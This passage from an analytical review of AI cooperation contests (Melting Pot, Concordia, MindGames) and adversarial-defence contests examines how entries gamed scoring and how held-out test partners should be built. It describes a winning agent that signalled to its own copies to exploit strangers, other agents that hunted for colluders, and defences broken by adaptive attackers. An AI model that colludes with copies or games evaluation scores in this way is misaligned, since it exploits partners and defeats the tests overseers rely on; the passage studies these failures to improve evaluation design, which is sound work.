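The top two teams also did very well in a few substrates and very badly in others. Uneven entries like these can win on a plain average because scores can go well above 1. An entry with normalised scores of 3, 2, 0.2 and 0.2 on the four substrates would average 1.35 and beat one that scored 1.1 on all of them. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked entries on each substrate separately. Their narrow confidence intervals don't solve this problem, since a different choice of four substrates could have produced a different winner.

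They also suspected that the held-out scenarios resembled the public ones more than they had intended. The held-out scenarios varied the number of focal agents, for instance, or mixed bots that reciprocate with bots that follow a convention. An entrant who had studied the 22 public scenarios would already have known the kinds of partners in the held-out ones. The contest is therefore good evidence that the winning programs worked with new individuals, but weaker evidence that they would work with new types of individual.

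Under the classes defined earlier, the winning entry is an exploit of the test setup. It gained from a gap between the score and the stated aim, and the organisers say that teams with hand-coded solutions "found loopholes". They don't report how the entry would have scored without its signals, so the size of the gain is unknown. The team broke no rule and put its code online. The Southampton programs that recognised one another in the 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament used much the same trick, but that tournament's organisers had invited teams of programs, while this contest was about cooperating with strangers.

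### Which abilities did the leaders have?

*Beyond the high score*, a 2025 reanalysis by Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, tries to infer which abilities each entry had from the pattern of its scores across the 51 scenarios. This could help distinguish entries that scored well by cooperating from those that did so by exploiting strangers.

The contest organisers had used labels to mark which of 16 demands each scenario makes on an agent, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicates and kept only the labels associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. Seven remained: visitor, reciprocity, convention following, forgiveness, teaching, time pressure and prosocial newcomers.

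For each entry, the model estimates an ability θⱼ for each demand j, and a base chance ρ, which stands in for the ability whenever a demand is absent. All of these lie between 0 and 1. The expected score in scenario i, also on a scale from 0 to 1, is a product of seven factors:

Λᵢ = ∏ⱼ λᵢⱼ, where λᵢⱼ = θⱼ if scenario i makes demand j, and λᵢⱼ = ρ if it doesn't.

Because the factors are multiplied, a strong ability can't fully make up for a missing one. The observed scores vary randomly around Λᵢ, and fitting the model gives the values of θ and ρ that best match them.

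One of the winning team's entries had a base chance of 0.837, a visitor ability of 0.974 and a reciprocity ability of 0.416. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, its expected score is 0.837⁷, or about 0.29. Each demand replaces one factor of 0.837 with the matching ability, so the expected score is about 0.33 if the only demand is being a visitor and about 0.14 if the only demand is reciprocity.

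All three of the winning team's entries had this profile. Their visitor abilities were close to 1, while most other entries' were between 0.5 and 0.75. Their reciprocity abilities were about 0.4, while most others' were between 0.5 and 0.8. Some lower-scoring entries also did better than the winning team's on convention following and prosocial newcomers. The entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or time pressure.

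The main finding is that entries with better overall scores had a higher base chance. For example, it was 0.85 for an entry from the second team and 0.79 for one from the eighth. Because the model multiplies seven factors, this small difference grows, and in a scenario with none of the demands the two entries would be expected to score 0.33 and 0.19. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leaders gained much of their advantage where the contest did not require prosocial ability, and that some teams may have aimed for this.

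The first part of that conclusion is plausible, but the model would tend to produce it whether or not it were true. Most scenarios lack most of the labels, so most of the factors in most of the products come from the base chance. Almost any entry with a high average score will therefore get a high base chance. The finding also doesn't show whether teams deliberately neglected cooperation or their agents were simply better at finding apples, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

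Some labels, including time pressure, partner choice and ostracism, appear in exactly the same scenarios, so an ability called "time pressure" could equally be an ability to choose partners. Other labels appear in so few scenarios that the estimates are very uncertain. The model predicted several entries' scores poorly, and the researchers interpreted only the profiles that explained at least a quarter of the variation.

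The model also ignores which substrate a scenario belongs to. Among the public scenarios, bots that reciprocate appear only in Clean Up and the prisoner's dilemma. If the held-out scenarios were similar, the winner's low reciprocity could partly reflect its poor results in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever caused them.

Finally, the abilities, like the contest score, come from the focal agents' own rewards. A visitor ability near 1 means that the winner earned a lot among strangers. A visitor that lets the altruists clean the river and eats their apples would get the same rating as one that helps. The model would also need the background agents' rewards to tell them apart.

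### The Concordia contest

Many of the same organisers ran a successor in 2024, the Concordia contest, using agents built on language models. Each agent describes its next action in ordinary English, and another language model, acting as game master, determines the outcome. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* lists promise-keeping, negotiation, reciprocity and compromise among the skills the contest was meant to test.

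The results are in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, by Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues. Every team had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could win by paying for a better one. Teams wrote the code around the model that manages the agent's memory, prompts and calculations.

There were five substrates:

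- In Pub Coordination, friends try to end up in the same pub although they prefer different ones.
- In Haggling, fruit merchants bargain over prices.
- In Labor Collective Action, workers decide whether to strike for higher pay or keep earning while others strike.
- In State Formation, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- In Reality Show, contestants talk and then play small games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

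Twenty-five teams submitted a final agent, and the organisers tested these in 14 held-out scenarios, again with residents and visitors. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest possible score in each scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than the "rational agent", a simple baseline from the organisers. Most of the others did about as well or worse.

The highest possible score may depend on what the partners do, so an average of 0.426 doesn't mean that the agents cooperated 43% of the time. Gemma 2 was also small even for 2024, so the result is a poor guide to how well current models cooperate.

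Several entrants said that their agents had scored much higher during development. Smith and colleagues think the agents may have overfit to the development scenarios. The scores may also have dropped because the held-out scenarios included some uncooperative populations, which would lower any agent's score, or because the organisers changed the evaluation model halfway through the contest, as entrants complained.

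The contest ended with cross-play, in which the top five entries and the baseline met one another. This reshuffled the order:

| Entry | Elo in the held-out scenarios | Elo in the final cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
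| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

The top five were nearly tied in the first stage. Only 26 Elo points separated first from fifth, and an agent with that lead is expected to come out ahead just 54% of the time. So it isn't surprising that the fourth-placed entry won the final. The fall of in2ai_megamind is more surprising. Elo ratings have the weaknesses described earlier, but three voting methods that the organisers also tried all ranked it first or tied for first in the held-out scenarios, and fourth or lower in the final.

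The two entries' designs may explain this. In2ai_megamind picked whichever of several "expert" personalities seemed best for countering its opponents. The winner, taehun_cgcal, looked for common ground among the other agents while also considering its own expected profit. Perhaps countering opponents worked against the organisers' background agents but not against other strong entries. This is only a guess, because there was just one final, with six agents.

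The Melting Pot winner's technique doesn't depend on the details of any substrate, so it counts as a general method. At least two teams in the conversation-based contest also tried to recognise allies. Secret AIgent looked for clones of itself to cooperate with, and Sherlock looked for potential colluders and behaved differently if it found any. They came 20th and 23rd of 26 agents on the organisers' Elo list. Recognition may be harder to exploit in open-ended conversation, or these two agents may have been weak in other ways.

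### Which lessons did Concordia apply?

The Concordia organisers made hand-written rules much less useful. Each team had to submit one agent for all the scenarios, and a rule such as lining up at the west wall has no obvious equivalent in a village council. The organisers also gave each copy of an agent a life story that its designers couldn't know in advance.

Elo ratings also made it harder to win through a huge score in one substrate, because they depend on how often an agent does better than others, not by how much. The contest didn't require a good result in every substrate, so an agent could still make up for failure in one by winning often in the rest.

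The held-out partners were more varied than in Melting Pot, because they included the leading entries as well as agents from the organisers. But the held-out scenarios were variations on the same five substrates, with a different time and place or a different number of players, so entrants did not face an entirely new kind of dilemma.

The most important lesson from Melting Pot was to measure an agent's effect on the other players. Concordia changed less in this respect and still ranked agents only by their own return. Smith and colleagues relied on the design of the scenarios, in which an agent is supposed to do well if and only if it takes up opportunities for mutual gain.

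Haggling shows why this may not be enough. Suppose a seller paid 1 coin for an apple that is worth 5 coins to the buyer. Both gain from any price between 1 and 5, so a good score requires a deal. At a price of 3, each gains 2 coins. At 4.5, the seller gains 3.5 and the buyer 0.5. If the score is the seller's own gain, it rewards making a deal at the highest price the buyer will accept. The organisers did have a language model read transcripts and rate agents for fairness and empathy. Agents with better ratings tended to earn more, which is encouraging, but the ratings were only a model's judgements and did not affect the ranking. Publishing the partners' returns would have been a more direct check.

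Concordia also had better labels for what each scenario required, because the organisers assigned them while designing the tasks, before seeing any results. Scores were lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, convention following or discouraging antisocial behaviour, with each requirement reducing the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

The labels still overlap. Four of the five substrates, all but Haggling, have the persuasion label, so an effect of persuasion is hard to separate from whatever else makes haggling over fruit easier than the other tasks. The coordination label has the same problem because only the pub scenarios have it.

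### MindGames

MindGames, a later contest for language-model agents, ran at NeurIPS in 2025. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76 teams submitted 944 agents. The contest wasn't strictly about cooperation, since it tested social and strategic reasoning more broadly, but one of its four games was a three-player prisoner's dilemma. In that game, players exchanged messages before each round and then chose, separately for each opponent, whether to cooperate.

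The players collected points as usual, but the final reward was +1 for whoever had the most points, including anyone tied for the lead, and −1 for everyone else. For example, suppose all three players cooperate for ten rounds with the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments. Each has 60 points, so they tie and all get +1. If one of them instead defects against a single opponent in the last round, the defector ends with 62 points, the victim with 57 and the third player with 60. The defector still gets +1, but the other two get −1.

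Defecting here doesn't raise a player's own reward, but it protects them if another player defects. The score also rewards only beating the other two players, not what the three achieve together. A player who earns 60 points in a cooperative game gets −1 if another has 62, while a player who earns 24 in a game of almost constant defection gets +1 if the others have 20 and 19.

In the division for small open models, In2AI's entry won 97.9% of its 195 games in the final stage. (The team's members had also taken part in the Concordia contest, where in2ai_megamind led the first stage.) The win rates of the division's five entries, weighted by games played, average almost exactly one third, as expected if every three-player game had a single winner. Games in which all three players cooperated to the end and shared first place must therefore have been very rare, if they happened at all.

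In2AI's agent may still have been cooperative. Two players who cooperate with each other can both outscore a third who always defects, so winning may require some cooperation. The team RLGaming reported that its trained agents had collapsed into always defecting, and its entry won only 1.9% of its games. But In2AI's 97.9% win rate doesn't show that its agent was a good partner.

MindGames also shows how an entry can benefit when the strangers it plays against make errors. RLGaming won the small-model division of Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles and deception. In 129 of RLGaming's 130 games, at least one opponent made an error, such as an invalid move, and in 61 games an opponent's error led to a forfeit. Wang and colleagues conclude that the Secret Mafia ranking mostly reflects which agents survived other agents' mistakes.

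Codenames was the game that depended most on helping a partner. One player gives a one-word clue, and a teammate guesses which words on the board it refers to. In2AI's agent, which had been almost unbeatable in the prisoner's dilemma, won 56.5% of its 69 Codenames games. With so few games, that is hardly distinguishable from the 50% an average entry would win. More than half of the games ended early because of an illegal clue.

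## How should a held-out population of partners be built?

In the Concordia contest, the agent that did best with the organisers' own background players came last when it played with the other leading entries, so the choice of partners can change which agent wins. To test cooperation with strangers, organisers have to choose where the partners come from, how much they differ from those used in development, and how many to use. They also have to decide how to mix the partners with the focal agents, how much feedback to give entrants, and what to score.

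Most of the evidence on these choices comes from research on zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork, two overlapping fields that study how agents can cooperate with partners they have never practised with. A common test is Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn the same reward for each soup they deliver.

### Where should the partners come from?

Agents trained by self-play, meaning only with copies of themselves, often fail with other partners. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that self-play agents in the game Overcooked did very well with themselves. When paired with a program that imitated human players, they did much worse than agents designed to play with that program. The same pattern appeared with real people, but it was weaker, so testing with an imitation program may exaggerate how badly an agent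 would do with people.

Organisers can write partners by hand, so they know exactly what each partner does and its behaviour doesn't depend on anyone's training method. One of the scripted partners in *ConventionPlay* (2026) is a stubborn tit-for-tat player that copies its partner's move only if the move belongs to a fixed set. But scripts take a lot of work for each new game, and an entrant who guesses the script can write a counter to it.

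Scripted partners can be a severe test for agents that have practised only with trained ones. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, gave agents records of play with trained partners and then tested them with scripted ones in a newer version of Overcooked. The agents were supposed to infer from recent play what kind of partner they had. They often scored below a random baseline and didn't improve over many episodes. This version of the game deducts points for wrong dishes, so an agent that cooks the wrong soup can score lower than one that achieves nothing.

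A second option is to train partners to behave in a set way. Trivedi and colleagues describe how the Melting Pot organisers did this:

1. They decided how a bot should behave and rewarded it for matching events in the game. For complex behaviour, they trained a network to pursue several goals and wrote a short script to switch between them. One such bot cleans the river only when other players are cleaning.
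2. They trained the bots alongside others that were likely to resemble future entries, because a bot also has to cope with strangers.
3. They ran each bot for 10 to 30 episodes with a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar bots, and rejected it if it didn't do what they had trained it to do.

A population of partners rewarded only for the game's score would leave out much of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked kitchen where onion soup takes fewer moves than tomato soup. Partners trained to maximise the score all make onion soup. A person who dislikes onions might fetch only tomatoes, and an agent trained with the onion-soup partners would then spoil that person's soup.

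Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, generate such preferences systematically. They give each partner the reward

r + w₁φ₁ + … + wₘφₘ,

where r is the game's own reward, φⱼ records whether event j has happened, and wⱼ is how much the partner likes or dislikes that event. A positive weight on picking up tomatoes produces a tomato cook. Keeping r in the formula discourages sabotage, and limits on the weights exclude very strange behaviour. The organisers still have to think of the events, and Wang and colleagues concede that a list of events may not fully represent the partners an agent will meet in use.

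They also compared several kinds of test partner with real people. In one kitchen, Counter Circuit, they ranked five training methods as follows:

| Training method | With people | With partners trained to set behaviours | With imitators of people | With self-play partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| FCP | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| MEP | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| COLE | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

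In a second kitchen, the rankings from partners with set behaviours and from imitators of people each differed from the human ranking by one swap of adjacent methods, while the self-play partners again ranked COLE too high. These results favour partners with set behaviours, but five methods in two kitchens are a small sample. The comparison may also overrate HSP, which trains agents with partners that have hidden preferences, much like the test partners.

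COLE's first place in the last column probably has a similar cause. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, found that COLE did best with partners trained by a standard self-play method, and suggests that COLE's training partners closely resemble these partners. Organisers should therefore avoid building the whole test population with a method that some entrants also use to create training partners.

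Other entrants' agents cost the organisers nothing, and independent designers may think of behaviour the organisers would miss. But the score then depends on who enters, and the entrants may be less independent than they look. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write programs for cooperative games. Programs from separate sessions worked well together, even when different companies' models had written them. The researchers note that shared knowledge from the models' training may have helped. If most teams in a contest use the same few coding models, there may be far fewer kinds of partner than entries.

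Organisers can also train a partner to expose the weaknesses of one particular entry, as local best response does in poker. In a cooperative game, maximising the entry's regret is a better goal than minimising its score. Regret is the best return any agent could get with that partner, minus the return the entry gets. A partner that blocks the kitchen door could make any entry score zero, but it causes no regret because no agent could do better with it. A partner that could score 180 points with the right teammate but scores 40 with the entry causes a regret of 140. This method requires new training for every entry, and the entries then face different partners, so the results are better suited to a warning published beside the ranking than to the ranking itself.

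### People and their imitators

People are the most relevant partners if the agent will work with people, but testing with them is expensive and no two groups are the same. Studies are usually small. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in Overcooked. Two of the agents had trained to cope with different conventions, but only one of these, CoMeDi, scored higher than the average with an expert human partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) had 73 people each play with agents from six methods in random order. Having each person play with every agent is a good design because a clumsy player then lowers all the scores alike.

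One compromise is to use programs trained on records of human play. Researchers have built some for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. They trained the programs on more than 147,000 human games and allow access only through an online evaluation service, so others can't easily train their own programs with them.

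Chirra and colleagues tested Hanabi agents with these imitators and with a hand-written bot that follows a published human convention for interpreting hints. The scores are out of 25:

| Agent | With itself | With separately made versions | With imitators of people | With the convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with more random choices | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
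| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Same, given the convention | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Self-play guided by a GPT-6 Astra program, given the convention | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

The second agent cooperates almost perfectly with separately trained versions of itself and has the lowest score with the imitators of people. Researchers in zero-shot coordination mostly compare methods by this kind of cross-play, and it can evidently be very misleading on its own. (High scores are still necessary, since a method whose own products can't cooperate will hardly do better with strangers.)

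The last two columns also differ, although both kinds of partner are based on human play. Off-belief learning, which restricts how an agent interprets its partner's past moves, scores 19.7 with one kind and 5.2 with the other. Organisers who used only one kind would judge the method quite differently depending on which they chose.

### How different should they be?

An entry can fail with a new partner because the two follow different conventions, or because the partner creates a situation that the entry has never encountered. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes. They trained ten self-play agents for each kitchen. In Counter Circuit, the agents averaged 163 points with themselves and 59 with one another.

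The researchers then trained ten more agents, again only with copies of themselves. This time they repeatedly paired the agents with one another, recorded the situations that arose, and started further practice from them. The new agents scored 184 with copies of themselves and 140 with one another. So more than half of the original gap came from unfamiliar situations, such as a plate on an unexpected counter, rather than from incompatible conventions. A contest in the original kitchens would mostly have tested whether agents can recover from surprises.

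Gessler and colleagues therefore designed new kitchens in which cooks see only part of the room and may have to agree on a convention while they play. In one of these kitchens, agents with the extra practice scored 161 when paired with themselves and −55 when paired with one another. This kitchen was a hard problem in 2025, but Chirra and colleagues report that programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 average 172 there when paired with programs from separate sessions. The model had two hours for each program and no access to the programs from other sessions. Organisers who reuse a published test should first check that it is still difficult for current systems.

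New partners can be new individuals of a familiar type, new types, or agents with different goals. According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), most tests of ad hoc teamwork vary the partners' style but give everyone the same reward. Testing a delivery robot with partners that differ only in their habits doesn't show that it can work with one whose owner has different priorities.

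It makes sense to include all three kinds and publish a separate score for each. If entries do well with new individuals and badly with new types, an average would hide the difference. Organisers should also avoid changing the partners and the environment at the same time. Concordia's held-out scenarios changed the time and place of the story as well as the partners, which makes a drop in scores harder to explain. Jing and colleagues keep separate tracks for unseen partners and unseen kitchens.

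Partners that behave differently may not test different skills. Suppose one cook delivers soup along the left corridor and another along the right, but the best way to help either is to stay by the pot and add onions. An entry that can do only this will do well with both. Wang and colleagues therefore choose partners whose best responses (the agents that work best with them) differ. They describe each best response by how often it causes various events, calculate the similarity of every pair, and choose a set of partners whose similarity matrix has a large determinant.

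If two partners' descriptions are scaled to length 1 and have similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c². It is 1 if the best responses have nothing in common, 0.19 if their similarity is 0.9, and 0 if they are identical. *JaxAHT* uses a more direct check, pairing every partner with every other partner's best response. If all the pairings do equally well, the partners are redundant, even if they look different.

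### How many partners?

Organisers can reduce the error in a score by adding scenarios or by running each scenario more often. Suppose the S scenarios are a random sample of the situations that the contest is about, and the organisers run each for E episodes. The variance of an entry's mean score is then

σₛ²/S + σₑ²/(S·E),

where σₛ is the standard deviation of its true average score between scenarios, and σₑ is the standard deviation between episodes of the same scenario. If σₛ is 0.3 and σₑ is 0.5, the standard errors are:

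| Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 80 | 0.043 |
| 51 | 20 | 0.045 |
| 204 | 20 | 0.022 |
| 14 | 80 | 0.082 |
| 14 | Unlimited | 0.080 |

Melting Pot's final used 51 scenarios with 80 episodes each. With these standard deviations, the organisers could have run a quarter as many episodes and lost almost no precision. If they had spread the same 4,080 episodes over 204 scenarios, the error would have halved. With 14 scenarios, as in Concordia, no number of repetitions brings it below 0.080. Adding partners therefore reduces the error more than adding episodes, although each new partner takes work to build, while another episode takes only computing time.

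Two corrections may matter in practice. First, when organisers compare two entries on the same scenarios, the difficulty of a scenario affects both, so σₛ should be the standard deviation of the difference between their scores, which is often smaller. Second, scenarios that share a substrate or a type of bot aren't independent, so even a contest with 51 scenarios can be a small sample of substrates. If scores also vary between substrates with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the contest uses four substrates, this adds 0.2²/4 to the variance and raises the first figure in the table from 0.043 to about 0.11.

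### How should focal and background agents mix?

The right mixture depends on how common the winning agent will be. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* gives the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and doesn't know whether they will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Its cars have to work in both cases, so Melting Pot tests agents both as the minority (visitor scenarios) and as the majority (resident scenarios).

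The original Melting Pot suite also had a third type, called universalization, in which every player is a copy of the same agent. It shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent, for example if nobody cleaned the river. Entrants can practise for this test because it needs no background agents, but it helps show why an agent fails.

In resident scenarios, an entry plays with both copies of itself and strangers. The Melting Pot winner's signals relied on this mix, since they let it recognise its copies and exploit the strangers. Cross-play removes the copies. In a seven-player game, the organisers could group one agent from each of four teams with three background agents, repeat this with many random groups, and average each agent's return. An agent that fires a beam to greet its copies would then waste its time, because it would get no reply.

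This doesn't stop an agent from exploiting everyone it meets, so some partners have to retaliate. Several teams could also agree on a common signal, as the members of the Southampton team did in the prisoner's dilemma. Cross-play with single copies can't replace resident scenarios, because it doesn't test whether a group stays cooperative when a stranger joins. Organisers could keep those scenarios and add impostor bots that replay an entry's opening moves and then behave as strangers. An entry that trusts anyone who gives the signal would then score lower.

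Scenarios full of copies of the same program may become a bigger problem as coding agents improve. Chirra and colleagues also asked models to write programs that did as well as possible with copies of themselves. Stronger models wrote programs that scored higher, but these programs lost more when they met separately written ones. When asked for programs that would work with unfamiliar programs, the stronger models did better at that too. The choice of what a contest rewards therefore matters more when entrants have good tools.

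### How much feedback should entrants get?

Feedback lets entrants find mistakes, such as the mixed-up colour codes that one Melting Pot team noticed on the last day. But feedback on the test partners allows adaptive overfitting. *JaxAHT* avoids this with three separate groups of partners, one for training, one for choosing each method's settings, and one for the final comparison.

Melting Pot came close to this arrangement, but its final also counted the 12 held-out scenarios on which entrants had already received scores. Ranking the teams on the other 39 alone would have made the final a test that nobody had seen, and would have raised the standard error in the example above only slightly, from 0.043 to 0.049.

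The practice partners should still include examples of each type the contest is meant to cover. Otherwise, entrants have to guess the organisers' aims, and a low score may mean only that they guessed wrong. Some types can stay secret if the contest is explicitly about coping with surprises.

### What should count towards the score?

Suppose two entries get these scores on four substrates, where 1.0 is the score of the best baseline:

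| | Substrate 1 | Substrate 2 | Substrate 3 | Substrate 4 | Plain mean | Mean with each score capped at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| Entry B | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

The plain mean picks A, and the capped mean picks B. A cap suits a contest meant to find an agent that is adequate everywhere, because A's two very high scores can no longer make up for its two failures. But with a cap, all entries above the baseline on every substrate tie, so the organisers need a second rule to separate them. Ranking the entries on each substrate, as Trivedi and colleagues suggest in hindsight, would not separate A and B if they were the only entrants, since each wins two substrates.

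The partners' abilities also affect the scores. A slow cook may limit any team to 40 points, while a fast one could reach 200. An entry that earns 36 points with the slow cook and 120 with the fast one has achieved 90% of what was possible with the slow cook but only 60% with the fast one. Wang and colleagues score entries by this percentage. They found that existing methods do worse with expert partners than with mediocre ones, which raw points would tend to hide.

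In practice, nobody knows the best possible return with a given partner, so researchers estimate it by training an agent with that partner alone. *JaxAHT* found that agents trained with many partners sometimes beat this estimate, perhaps because some partners are hard to learn from, and it raised the estimate whenever that happened. Contest organisers could do the same, but then one entrant's unusually good result would change the other entrants' percentages.

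None of these scores measures whether an entry did well by making its partners worse off. Agapiou and colleagues point out that adding up everyone's reward doesn't help in purely competitive substrates, because the total is always zero. A more flexible method is to run each scenario with a reference agent in the focal seats, record what the background agents earn, and deduct from an entry's score any shortfall it causes. In the earlier example of three players with ten walls each, two copies that shoot the stranger average 15 points, but the stranger loses 10. With equal weights on the average and the loss, they would score 5, while copies that keep the peace would score 10.

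Such a deduction would be wrong for some partners. An entry that stops a free rider from living off other players' work lowers the free rider's return, which may be what the organisers want. They should decide in advance which background agents' returns count, and leave out aggressors and free riders. They could also publish how unequal the background agents' returns are, since a good average may hide one player who gets nothing.

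### Can any sample represent future partners?

Chirra and colleagues object that a population of partners can be diverse and held out without representing the partners an agent will meet in the real world, so they tested their Hanabi agents only with bots based on human play. The two kinds of human-based bot gave very different results, which supports the objection but also undermines their remedy. The error formula doesn't solve this problem, because it measures the uncertainty from having few scenarios and assumes that they come from the right population.

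Organisers can limit the damage by publishing results for each type of partner. Suppose one entry scores 0.9 with partners that reciprocate and 0.3 with free riders, and another scores 0.6 with both. The first is better only if more than half of future partners reciprocate. A single average builds in the organisers' guess about that share, but with separate scores a host can use its own. Nash averaging would not solve this, because it too can only reweight the partners already in the test.

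Separate scores don't show how the winner will do with types of partner that nobody thought of, or with partners that change because of the winner. If thousands of people start using the winning agent, others will learn to exploit it, and no population built before the contest can include them. Organisers can test for this only by running the winner again later, with partners built by people who have studied it.

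The objection also applies more strongly to good results than to bad ones. If an agent fails with a competent and reasonable partner, that refutes the claim that it cooperates with strangers in general, however the organisers chose the partner. How strongly success with all 51 partners supports that claim depends on how hard the organisers tried to find one the agent couldn't handle.

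## Do winning entries in AI safety contests hold up afterwards?

The winning defence in a 2017 safety contest fell to 0% accuracy about six months later against attackers who knew how it worked. Winning detectors of tampered models have also done badly when researchers prepared the tampered models differently. Winning entries that demonstrated model failures have held up better, although newer models no longer show many of those failures.

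These results reflect the different claims behind the entries. A demonstrated failure is a set of inputs on which existing models go wrong, and one clear example proves that the failure exists. A defence should keep a model working properly whatever an attacker does within the rules, but a winning defence has only withstood the attackers who took part. A detector should reveal whether someone has tampered with a model, and it has a similar problem because people can tamper in ways its designers never saw. (So does the winner of a cooperation contest, whose next partner may be unlike any in the test.)

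### A winning defence

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. The change to an image can be too small for a person to notice. In 2017 Google Brain held a contest at NeurIPS with separate tracks for programs that alter images and for classifiers that try to classify the altered images correctly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the final round set 107 defences against 156 attacks on 5,000 secret images. The attack programs had no access to the defences and could change each pixel by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A defence's score was the share of altered images it labelled correctly, averaged over all the attacks.

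The winning team, TSAIL, trained a network to clean up each image before the classifier received it. The team's paper, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), reports that the training images came from 14 kinds of attack and that the entry averaged the outputs of four protected classifiers.

After the contest, the organisers also calculated how each defence did against whichever attack hurt it most:

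| Place | Entry | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

A defence's average score barely reflects its worst result because the average covers so many attacks. Judging by the published scores, 145 attacks counted after the organisers left out those that crashed or ran out of time. One attack that cuts a defence's accuracy from 96% to 12% therefore lowers its average by only about 0.6 points, but a real attacker can use the strongest attack every time. If the organisers had ranked the defences by their worst result, the 24th-place entry would have won. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) points out that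 defences trained with its proposed method did better than the winner in the worst case.

*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, April 2018) tested the winning team's method using its published code and models, assuming an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. An existing attack technique, unmodified, reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% while changing each pixel by at most 4 steps, the smallest limit in the contest.

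This doesn't contradict the contest result, because the contest's attackers didn't know about the defence. Athalye and Carlini argue that resisting such attackers has little value, since any serious attacker would consider that there might be a defence. In their experience, defences that fail against attackers with full access also tend to fail against those without it.

Attacks without access to the defences improved too. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) describes a new attack that succeeded 73.0% of the time on average against the contest's top defences and some baselines, compared with 66.4% for the contest's best attack. The attack in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019) succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against a different set of six defences, which included the contest's top three. Neither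 average is for the winning defence alone, but both suggest that its worst result in the contest predicted its later performance better than its score of 95.3% did.

The winner counts as a general method under the classes defined earlier, because a team could train the same kind of clean-up network for other images. However, the protection it gave did not generalize.

### Why a held-out set is too weak

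A secret test set works well when the entry doesn't affect the data it will later face. For example, tomorrow's delivery requests in a hospital don't depend on which software steers the carts. An attacker, however, can study a defence and then choose inputs meant to defeat it.

Let acc(d, a) be the accuracy of defence d against attack a. Let C be the attacks entered in the contest, and A all the attacks that the defence is supposed to withstand. Since C is only a part of A,

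min over A of acc(d, a) ≤ min over C of acc(d, a) ≤ average over C of acc(d, a).

The contest ranked defences by their average accuracy against the submitted attacks, but users need to know a defence's worst-case accuracy against the attacks they might face. The winning defence averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against the most effective submitted attack. If users might face attackers who know the defence, its worst-case accuracy is 0%, based on Athalye and Carlini's result.

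Keeping more test inputs secret wouldn't solve this. If a filter fails on one in 10,000 inputs, a test with 1,000 random inputs would miss the weakness about 90% of the time. An attacker who finds one input that the filter fails on can keep reusing it, so the filter could fail on nearly every attack in actual use.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes a follow-up contest at NeurIPS 2018 that used a stricter score. The organisers ran the five best entries from an attack track against each defence and measured the smallest change to an image that made the defence fail. On average, the winning defence required changes 11.4% larger than the runner-up did. This scoring reduces the influence of weak attacks, but contestants still supplied the attacks.

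### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a defence has no failures in 1,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^1,000. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.003.

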